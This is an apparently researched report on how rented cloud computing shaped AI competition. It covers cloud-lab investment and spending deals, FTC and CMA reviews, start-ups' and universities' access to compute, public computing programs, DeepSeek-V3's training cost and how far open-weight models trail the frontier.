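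The cloud companies got equity in the labs and a share of their revenue. According to press reports, that share in each partnership included revenue from models the lab sold directly, so the cloud company gained even when a customer bypassed its cloud. FTC staff noted that an investor with such a stake might consider limiting other developers' access to its computers. Suppose a lab earns $2 of revenue for every $1 it spends renting chips from the cloud company, which receives 10 percent of that revenue. Each dollar of chip rental then brings the cloud company an extra 20 cents, so an outsider would have to pay 20 percent more to be as profitable a customer.

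The labs also had to spend much of the investment with the investor, which FTC staff call "circular spending". In the first Amazon–Anthropic deal, for example, Amazon invested $4 billion and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. A cloud company in such a deal gets its $4 billion back as sales. If it costs the company 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing, its shares in the lab end up costing it $2.4 billion. A pension fund would have had to pay the full $4 billion.

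The risk to the cloud company is also smaller. In one internal document, a cloud company calculated that even if its partner ran out of money, the company would recover its spending on equipment and could rent the machines to others or use them itself.

This arrangement lets a cloud company offer a lab better terms than any other investor can and still profit. A competing lab without a cloud company behind it has to raise money from investors who bear the whole risk, and smaller cloud companies lose the chance to bid for the partnered lab's business.

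Circular spending can also make a cloud business look healthier than it is, if its sales consist partly of its own money. This was a reasonable worry in 2023 and is a weaker one now, at least for Anthropic, because the commitments have outgrown the investments:

| Deal | Investment | Spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, 2023 | $4 billion | at least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic, 2023 | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |
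| Microsoft–Anthropic, November 2025 | up to $5 billion | at least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon–Anthropic, 2026 | $18 billion, rising to as much as $33 billion | at least $110 billion |
| Amazon–OpenAI, 2026 | up to $50 billion | about $138 billion |

Amazon's money could cover at most 30 percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Customers have therefore paid for most of its computing so far.

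But the larger commitments are riskier for the lab. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute, more than the $34 billion that the three minimums require in an average year, so the minimums will constrain it only if it has to cut back.

### How the terms could shut out competitors

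A spending commitment makes it hard for other cloud companies to win a lab's business, even without an exclusivity clause. Until Anthropic reaches its minimum with Amazon, using another Amazon chip costs it nothing extra because it owes the money anyway, so a new cloud company would have to compete with a price of zero. This matters little during a shortage, when Anthropic uses all the chips it can get, but could matter a lot in a glut.

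FTC staff also described "parity" clauses. One partnership effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own API before it was available on its partner's cloud, or from selling substantially better models through the API than on that cloud. One cloud company had asked for equal treatment on prices, features, marketing and the commissions that the lab paid its salespeople. Terms like these stop a lab from steering customers toward the cheapest channel and prevent small cloud companies from attracting customers with exclusive launches.

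The labs' demand also left less computing for everyone else. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Another internal document said that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this was encouraging hoarding. These documents are the study's best evidence that other developers went without GPUs. They don't show that the partnerships caused this, because the rush for chips that ChatGPT set off would have caused a shortage anyway.

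The partners' discounts are harder to judge. Google advertised about 56 percent off some GPU machines to anyone who committed for three years, and FTC staff found that some partners got significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones. But large customers often negotiate prices in private, and the study didn't collect them. Anthropic and OpenAI may have paid what any customer of their size would have paid.

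The partnerships taught the cloud companies a lot about the AI labs' businesses and technology. One cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. In some partnerships, engineers from one company could work at the other, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Another saw its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the kinds of data centers and chips AI would need in the future.

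This information can't have reached competitors that had no partner of their own, and it helps the cloud companies in a business where they compete with the labs. All three sell their own models alongside their partners' on platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, so they can see which models customers choose, including those from developers with no partnership. Microsoft's platform listed nearly 1,700 models in 2024. Labs find it hard to avoid such platforms, which accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Google began offering OpenAI's models, it promised that business customers' data would not be used to train models. That promise doesn't stop Google from counting how often customers use each model.

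Finally, moving to another cloud is slow and expensive. Cloud companies charge "egress" fees for moving data out, and AI labs store enormous amounts of it. Software for one type of chip often won't run on another, since Nvidia's CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. At the time of the study, developers could use Amazon's and Google's own chips only by renting them from those companies, so a lab that had written its software for Amazon's Trainium chips would have to change both its cloud and its chips to leave. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips.

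Anthropic limits this risk by dividing its work among several suppliers. This requires maintaining software for each type of chip, which a lab with a few dozen engineers would struggle to do.

### What the other side says

FTC staff wrote that they hadn't assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and that working out the effect on competition would take evidence from other companies, which they didn't collect. Their section on possible harms describes "areas to watch".

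Two of the agency's commissioners thought even this went too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the study because it explained how the partnerships worked, but called the section on harms speculation. He advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", since the staff had looked at only three partnerships and finished within a year. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, but wrote that the study "leaves no doubt" that Amazon, Google and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets.

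Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, was also worried about those companies. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to their dominance and wanted the agency to make sure they didn't take control of AI developers to protect themselves. His criticism of the evidence is fair where the staff discuss what cloud companies might do, but less fair to the internal documents on start-ups and GPU hoarding in the same section, which record what the companies themselves observed.

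One of the cloud companies has said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and negotiated the cloud contract. The FTC study offers some evidence against this, as the documents suggested to staff that more than one of the five companies may have seen the investments and the cloud commitments as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for a partnership. Separate teams could still have negotiated, but they were probably working toward the same deal.

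The best argument for the partnerships is that they paid for two strong competitors to Google. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and DeepMind's team now builds Google's Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic remained separate companies, although internal documents show that some of the cloud companies had considered buying their partners. Both labs depended on rented chips to reach the frontier, so without these deals, probably fewer companies would be there and a larger share of them would belong to technology giants.

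The argument is weaker for Anthropic, because Google is one of its largest backers. It also offers little evidence about developers that had no such partner. A deal can help one developer compete at the frontier while making it harder for later ones to reach it.

The cloud companies have done very well as investors in the labs. Fortune (2026) named Amazon and Google as the early investors likely to gain most from Anthropic's listing. Amazon may hold up to 12 percent of Anthropic, and a 12 percent stake would have been worth about $116 billion at the $965 billion valuation of that time.

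### What the competition authorities decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships as possible mergers and closed every case without a full investigation. Before the CMA can consider whether a deal harms competition, UK law requires it to establish that one company has gained at least "material influence" over another and that the business is large enough in the UK to qualify for review.

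None of the three cases got that far. In September 2024 the CMA found that it could not investigate the Amazon deal because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. Two months later it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The Microsoft case took longest, ending in March 2025. The CMA thought that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control, which would have counted as a new merger. One reason was that OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's computers after the changes of January 2025.

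These decisions are therefore weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. The CMA warned against reading the Microsoft decision as clearing the partnership of competition concerns. Merger law works best for a sale, where control changes hands on a known date, and is hard to apply to a relationship that builds up over years through chips, licenses and spending commitments.

The CMA was more critical of the cloud market as a whole. In July 2025, after a separate inquiry, it concluded that competition in UK cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage, and very few customers switched provider in any year. The CMA blamed egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's higher prices for some of its software when customers run it on other companies' clouds. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider, early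 in 2026, whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on how they do business.

### After exclusivity

The end of exclusivity helped OpenAI and the companies that wanted its business. OpenAI no longer has to wait for Microsoft to finish a data center, and Amazon and Google can offer OpenAI's models to customers who don't use Azure. A bank that keeps its records on Google Cloud may soon be able to use them there without moving its records.

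Much of the old arrangement remains. Microsoft is still a major shareholder, receives part of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and can use its technology until 2032. In the contracts of late 2025 and early 2026 alone, OpenAI promised to spend about $390 billion with Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI is no longer required to run its models on a particular company's cloud, but it has committed much of its spending for years.

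Some cloud companies have also begun to invest in more than one lab. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had different backers among the cloud companies. By late 2026 two of the three largest, Amazon and Microsoft, owned shares in both labs, so they will profit whichever does better. The third, Google, owned part of Anthropic and had begun to offer OpenAI's models.

The change may even have made it harder for new developers to get chips. While Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, OpenAI's demand fell mainly on Microsoft. Now OpenAI can compete for capacity at every large provider, and so can Anthropic.

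## What did rented computing do for start-ups and universities?

Cloud companies promised to democratize AI for organizations that could not afford their own data centers, such as start-ups and universities. Rented computing made it much easier to start an AI company, but many AI start-ups now depend on a few suppliers, some of which sell competing products. Universities gained less. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

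Start-ups rely on other companies in different ways, depending on what they make. Many build products on another company's model, others adapt open-weight models on rented chips, and a few train large models themselves.

### Building on another company's model

A start-up that checks legal contracts can send each one to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. It needs no GPUs of its own and few machine learning experts, which is roughly what the cloud companies were offering in 2018.

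Computing bills can take a large part of a start-up's revenue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in January 2023 that companies selling generative AI applications spent 20 to 40 percent of their revenue on running and adapting models. The firm thought that model developers passed about half of their own revenue on to cloud companies, so perhaps 10 to 20 percent of all generative AI revenue went to cloud companies. These were an investor's rough guesses, made weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the shares have probably changed.

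Start-ups therefore depend on their suppliers' prices. In November 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model, at four times the price of the previous version. A start-up that spent 30 percent of its revenue on the old model would have spent 120 percent on the new one for the same amount of text. It could have stayed on the old model until Anthropic retired it, or moved to a competitor's. Such increases are unusual, since prices for a given level of ability have mostly fallen, but start-ups can't control them.

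A supplier can also refuse to sell. Windsurf made a coding assistant that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. Windsurf could still buy some access through other companies that ran Claude, but not enough for all its users. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and in July Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its engineers. Cognition, another coding start-up, bought what remained.

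Model marketplaces run by the cloud companies let a start-up switch between models from several developers through one account, so it depends less on any one AI lab but more on the cloud company. That company is unlikely to be neutral, since all three cloud companies in the partnerships that the FTC studied also develop models themselves. When the FTC published its study, Lina Khan, then its chair, said such partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The study's evidence for this came mostly from the GPU shortage of 2023, which did more harm to start-ups that needed chips than to those that only paid to use a model.

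### Cloud credits and open-weight models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all give start-ups free credits to spend on their clouds. In 2024 Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 over two years, and Amazon offered up to $1 million each to 80 companies in a special program. At the median advertised price in October 2026, $3.53 an hour, $1 million buys about 283,000 hours on an H100, enough to run 32 of them for a year. That is a lot for a company with ten employees, but it is only about 1 percent of the 28 million chip-hours that a training run of 10^26 operations takes even at full speed.

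Credits cost the cloud company less than their face value, particularly when the chips would otherwise be idle. They usually expire after a year or two, and by then the start-up has stored its data with that provider and written software for its services. Switching providers means redoing some of that work. In April 2024 Amazon began letting start-ups spend credits on other developers' models, including Anthropic's, through its Bedrock marketplace. A new company can therefore run on Amazon's credits for its first year, and it is likely to keep using and paying for Amazon's services afterward.

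Start-ups that adapt open-weight models have more freedom. A company that wants a model to answer questions about insurance claims can download one, train it further on several thousand examples of good answers, and run the result on rented machines. The extra training might take eight H100s for a day, which costs a few hundred dollars. Nobody can take away a model the company has downloaded, and the company can move it to whichever provider is cheapest, so competition between specialist GPU clouds helps this group most.

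A start-up that rents computing still depends on the price of chips. Running 64 H100s around the clock for a year would have cost it about $950,000 under a contract signed in October 2025 and $1.3 million under one signed in March 2026. It also needs large companies to keep publishing strong models on terms it can accept. Meta's license for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. That hardly affects a start-up, but Meta could write a stricter license for its next model, or not publish it.

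### The companies that tried to train at the frontier

Several start-ups raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train large models of their own. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with the investor Reid Hoffman. The company raised about $1.5 billion, made a chatbot called Pi, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave. At the 2023 rate of about $3 an hour per chip, renting that many cost about $580 million a year, so the whole $1.5 billion would have paid for about two and a half years.

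In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his team and took a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology. It paid $650 million in all, according to the Reuters report cited in TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger*. Microsoft was already an investor in Inflection and its cloud provider, as Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* notes, and was also the main backer of Inflection's competitor OpenAI. Inflection continued as a much smaller company that sold AI to businesses.

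Two similar deals, involving Adept and Character.AI, followed within five months. Adept was building software to operate other programs for users, and Character.AI let people talk to invented characters. Both had trained their own models.

| Start-up | Money raised | Buyer | Reported payment | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | a small company selling AI to businesses |
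| Adept | about $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million | about a third of the staff, working on software agents |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | Google, August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | a popular app that relied more on other developers' models |

All three buyers hired the start-up's founders and many of its researchers but left the company in existence. They also paid it a license fee, which it could pass on to its investors. Investors in Character.AI did very well, and those in Adept got roughly their money back. Each deal still removed an independent group that was trying to build leading models.

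Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for models. Character.AI said it would make more use of models from other developers. The cost of computing was clearly a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Pi only ever had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, and Character.AI's millions of users paid very little. A company with strong sales could have raised more, as Anthropic did.

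Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran into financial trouble and did not find a buyer in time. It reportedly expected to spend $99 million on rented computing in 2023 against revenue of $11 million. New investors rescued it in June 2024, after its suppliers agreed to forgive about $100 million of debt and release it from some $300 million of future payments. Renting let the company start training without buying chips, but also let it run up bills it could not pay.

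The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA reasoned that a team with the right know-how may be enough for a merger "even without further assets", as quoted by TechRepublic. It cleared the deal in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The decision closed a possible loophole for later deals, but it could not help competition much in this case, because a company about to run out of money for chips will not be a strong competitor for long, whoever hires its staff.

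Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, kept going. Microsoft invested €15 million in February 2024 and began offering its models on Azure. The deal was one of five in AI that the CMA had examined, according to the law firm Weil, and it did not lead to a full investigation. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Mistral had advantages that Inflection lacked, including a line of smaller models that were cheaper to train and European customers who wanted a supplier outside the United States. It also no longer relied only on rented chips, announcing in 2025 a data center near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs.

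Reflection, a US AI developer, raised $2 billion in October 2025, mostly from a group led by Nvidia. In 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month to rent chips. At that rate, the $2 billion would last about 13 months. Newcomers can still rent enough computing to approach the frontier, but they need to raise money again every year or so or find customers very quickly.

### Fewer papers from most universities

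University researchers could rent computing too. Nur Ahmed, then at Western University in Canada, and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech tested whether AI research had become more open. For *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), they collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Conferences matter more than journals in computer science, and publishing at the best ones helps academics win permanent jobs.

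Estimating what would have happened without the deep learning boom was difficult. Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a surprise that suddenly made GPUs important in AI. They compared ten AI conferences with 47 others on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less.

They used the generalized synthetic control method, which estimates a few underlying trends from the 47 comparison conferences. It then uses the years before 2012 to work out how closely each AI conference followed those trends, and predicts how many papers a given group, such as large technology firms, would have published there in later years. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

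| Group with at least one author on the paper | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms on the Fortune Global 500 list | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 and 101–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The effect on technology firms was close to zero at first and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Firms outside the top ten, which included Google and Microsoft, also had a combined increase of about 20 papers.

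Much of the elite universities' gain came from papers they wrote with companies. These rose by about 26 per conference for the top 50 universities, compared with 4 for universities ranked 301 to 500. If that estimate is comparable to the one for all their papers, roughly two-thirds of the elite universities' extra papers had a company author. A professor at a leading university could get access to a large cluster by working with the company that owned it, but professors elsewhere were less likely to have that option.

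The result held up in several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they ran the analysis as if software engineering conferences had been affected, or as if the shock had come in 2009. Using a different ranking halved the gain for the top 50 universities, to 19 papers, but the loss for those ranked 201 to 300 remained. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51 to 200 also lost ground.

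The paper is weaker on why this happened. AlexNet made GPUs more valuable, but it also set off a race for deep learning experts and made large private datasets more useful, and the method measures only their combined effect. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate compute by using OpenAI's estimates of the largest training runs. One standard deviation more compute was associated with 29 extra papers per AI conference for firms and 4 for elite universities. But there is only one compute figure per year for the whole field, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as salaries, would produce much the same pattern.

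In paper abstracts from one large AI conference, firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more often, while universities ranked 301 to 500 wrote more about older methods and reducing computation. The difference could reflect a shortage of compute at the lower-ranked universities, a shortage of people trained in deep learning, or both.

Ahmed and Wahed say that lower-ranked universities published about 25 percent fewer papers than they otherwise would have. That figure is probably too high. It comes from dividing the loss of 6 papers by an average of 22 per conference, but that average includes many small conferences outside AI, and the AI conferences were among the largest.

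### What academics could run

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute when they were released. University laboratories built about 65 percent of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built 81 percent in 2022. Because the cutoff moves with the field, these shares are a fair measure of who was near the front, but they don't measure how many people could build something useful.

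Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies alone built 16 of them, and universities alone built one. The largest text-style model from an academic team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences. Even with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the team used less than 1 percent of the compute used for the largest industry model.

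Academics kept working on large models, but they increasingly studied ones that companies had released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3 percent of papers at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, studied or used a model from the BERT family. Some companies don't release their most powerful models, and Besiroglu and colleagues worry that outside experts will find it harder to check the most powerful models if they can't build similar ones.

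Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, most of them doctoral students. The typical researcher could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and some could use them for weeks. Two-thirds rated their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some waited two or three days for access, and 41 percent could not use more than one machine together. The sample is small, and people who are unhappy with their equipment may have been more likely to answer.

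The 85 percent without a cloud budget relied on machines that their universities owned. Khandelwal and colleagues explain this mostly by price. A server with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years:

$650,000 ÷ (8 GPUs × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.86 per GPU-hour

At that rate, buying is cheaper if the server is busy for more than about 31 percent of the five years, before counting electricity and staff. A server that a whole department shares will easily be that busy. Amazon charges more than specialist GPU clouds, so renting from one of those would have made the comparison closer.

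Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what such machines can train. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a small language model for research that its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s, the same job would take 41 days with standard settings. Software that compiles the model for the chips and splits it across their memory cut this to 18 days. Two older gaming GPUs that cost about $4,000 in total would need more than three months.

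Their 18-day run uses about 1,700 GPU-hours. Renting that time at $1.86 an hour would cost about $3,200, and under $10,000 even at three times the price, while the machine costs $85,000 to buy. Renting was therefore far cheaper for a single experiment, but most of the researchers surveyed had no money for it. Howard's 2018 argument that anyone could rent a large computer for a short time was true for them only in principle. A student who can use the department's server for free but has no grant that pays cloud bills can't benefit from renting.

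Even with better software, larger models still take a long time to train. Pythia-6.9B, with seven times as many parameters, would take 77 days on eight A100s. It is still far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Is compute really the limit?

The strongest evidence against the compute explanation comes from a 2022 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET contacted people in the United States who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, or who worked on AI in industry. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, about two-thirds of them from academics.

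In a survey of academic and industry researchers, 90 percent said that specialized knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had dropped or turned down projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project.

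CSET concluded in a 2023 report that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress. Musser, the report's lead author, wrote in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field rather than a few "important but anomalous" language models.

Both sets of findings can be right, partly because they measure different things. GPU-hours don't account for the speed of the GPU. Khandelwal and colleagues list the A100 at more than four times the speed of the RTX 3090, a gaming chip that many academics use, so a student and a company engineer who each report 1,000 hours may have done very different amounts of calculation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors at NeurIPS in 2021 used hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think hours are still a better measure than cost, because more respondents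 could report hours and people who use machines their university already owns may report a cost of zero.

Researchers also choose projects they can finish. One respondent wrote that they avoided projects that a lack of compute would block, and had "several lifetimes worth of projects" without them. That person would truthfully say that compute was not a constraint, but would still not be working on large models. Somebody who had left AI research because of the cost would probably not have been in the sample, as CSET found most of its academics through recent papers at top conferences. The response was also low, at 533 from a pool of roughly 31,000 people.

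CSET's data show that compute does limit some research. Respondents who used the most GPU-hours worried most about having enough compute, and the academics among them were the most worried of all. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. About three-quarters of all respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, though 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

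The survey took place months before ChatGPT came out. Since then, many more researchers have wanted to study large language models, so the heavily constrained group has probably grown. In 2023 CSET also supported its case by saying that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing, but that slowdown did not happen.

Talent and compute are hard to separate. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster takes specialized engineers, whom universities rarely employ. Companies can offer researchers both high salaries and more chips. Large firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to one count that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Most academics in the survey did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which suggests that pay and other attractions matter more to most of them. Compute was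 a bigger factor for the heaviest users.

The survey therefore weakens Ahmed and Wahed's explanation more than their main result. Companies and rich universities did take a growing share of papers at the leading conferences, but ordinary papers were often limited by a shortage of skilled people rather than of computing power. No university had enough of either to build a model near the frontier.

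### Public computing programs

The United States began to address the problem with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its pilot, which started in January 2024, matches researchers with computers, data and software from government laboratories and companies, so researchers don't have to pay commercial prices. By its second anniversary, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 teams and educators after two and a half years.

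The NAIRR pilot has helped smaller universities. Government Technology reports that Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University, who is developing humanoid robots for farms, needed more computing than his campus had. The pilot gave him time at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Another team cut the training time of a model for diagnosing epilepsy from weeks to days.

The pilot is modest in scale. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a specialist GPU cloud, gave it one million H100-hours. Divided equally among 900 teams, that would be about 1,100 hours each, enough to train Pythia-1B once. Some teams received more, because Voltage Park was one of more than 25 private partners, some of which contributed other things. But a single training run of 10^26 operations would use at least 28 times Voltage Park's gift.

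*The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NSF is now making the program permanent. In September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center. The money pays for a shared website, training, support, and coordination of the NSF programs and private partners that supply the machines. A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for regional AI computing hubs. Gelles and colleagues mention proposals for NAIRR worth $2.25 billion, so the sums announced so far are a small part of what its supporters wanted.

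New York has spent more per researcher. Its Empire AI consortium of public and private universities has a budget of $500 million. In August 2026 it finished a $40 million machine, which the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) calls the most powerful academic research computer in the country. More than 300 projects were already waiting to use it. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $40 million on compute about every nine hours.

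Pooling machines makes the largest difference. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss program with 10,000 H100-class GPUs for all the country's universities. At a third of full speed, and with no other users, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a year. The Swiss institutions used part of the system to train Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model that they published in full in September 2025. No American university could have done this on its own servers, and few could have afforded to rent the chips.

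A public program has to choose between a few such projects and hundreds of small ones. Gelles and colleagues warn that offering compute to everyone could widen the gap among academics, because those who already use a lot would be the quickest to ask for more. In their survey, 325 researchers said government grants would be useful, and 268 said the same of government computing. Several argued that researchers know better than officials what they need. Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies have little reason to do, such as testing the safety of large models, explaining how they work, and building models for neglected diseases or less common languages.

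## What is the best evidence that the field did widen?

Swiss institutions trained Apertus on part of a public cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Nine months before they published it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a considerably stronger model trained on about 2,000 GPUs. The reported cost was $5.6 million, which thousands of companies and universities could raise, so the optimists of 2018 seemed to be right. Open-weight models have kept improving since, and by December 2026 anyone could download one about as good as the best closed model of three months earlier. Rented chips are only part of the reason for this progress, and probably not the largest part.

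### A strong model for $5.6 million

DeepSeek published the figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It comes from a simple multiplication:

(2.664 million + 0.119 million + 0.005 million) GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The first number is for the main training stage, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The second stage taught it to handle longer documents, and the third was post-training. DeepSeek used H800s, and the main stage ran on 2,048 of them for just under two months.

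Some people doubted that so little computing was enough, but the GPU-hours hold up. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in many small groups, and for each token the program picks a few groups and skips the rest, so only 37 billion parameters do any work. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

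The chips would have had to average about a third of their top speed to do this in the reported time, which is plausible for a well-run job. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure.

Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took, and on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes the Llama model as comparable to DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the models' designs, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion.

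DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. The company wrote that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 12 to 23 percent of research computing. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research computing cost about $25 million to $45 million.

DeepSeek also needed the chips. If each H800 cost about $30,000, roughly the price of an H100 at the time, the 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $61 million, and servers and networking would have doubled that.

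DeepSeek is a weak example of a developer renting its computing power. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek trained the model on what it calls "our cluster". Its founder, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought thousands of GPUs. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the US bans on shipping advanced chips.

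To rent the same computing power, another team would have needed 2,048 connected GPUs for two months. That was feasible in 2024 and most of 2025, when providers had spare chips, but in early 2026 SemiAnalysis struggled to find 64.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several other companies now publish open-weight models alongside DeepSeek. In December 2026 the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. Z.ai and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France also publish strong models. Amazon's Ergo led among American open-weight models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its 975-billion-parameter Inkling in July.

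When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) pointed out that this put it ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. No open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier before.

The closed models' lead is easier to understand in days than in points. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) matches each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on another Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

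Other groups measure the same gap with different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for cybersecurity alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier round of CAISI's tests.

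| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 | Raschka |
| General index, from January 2026 | the best at each date | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
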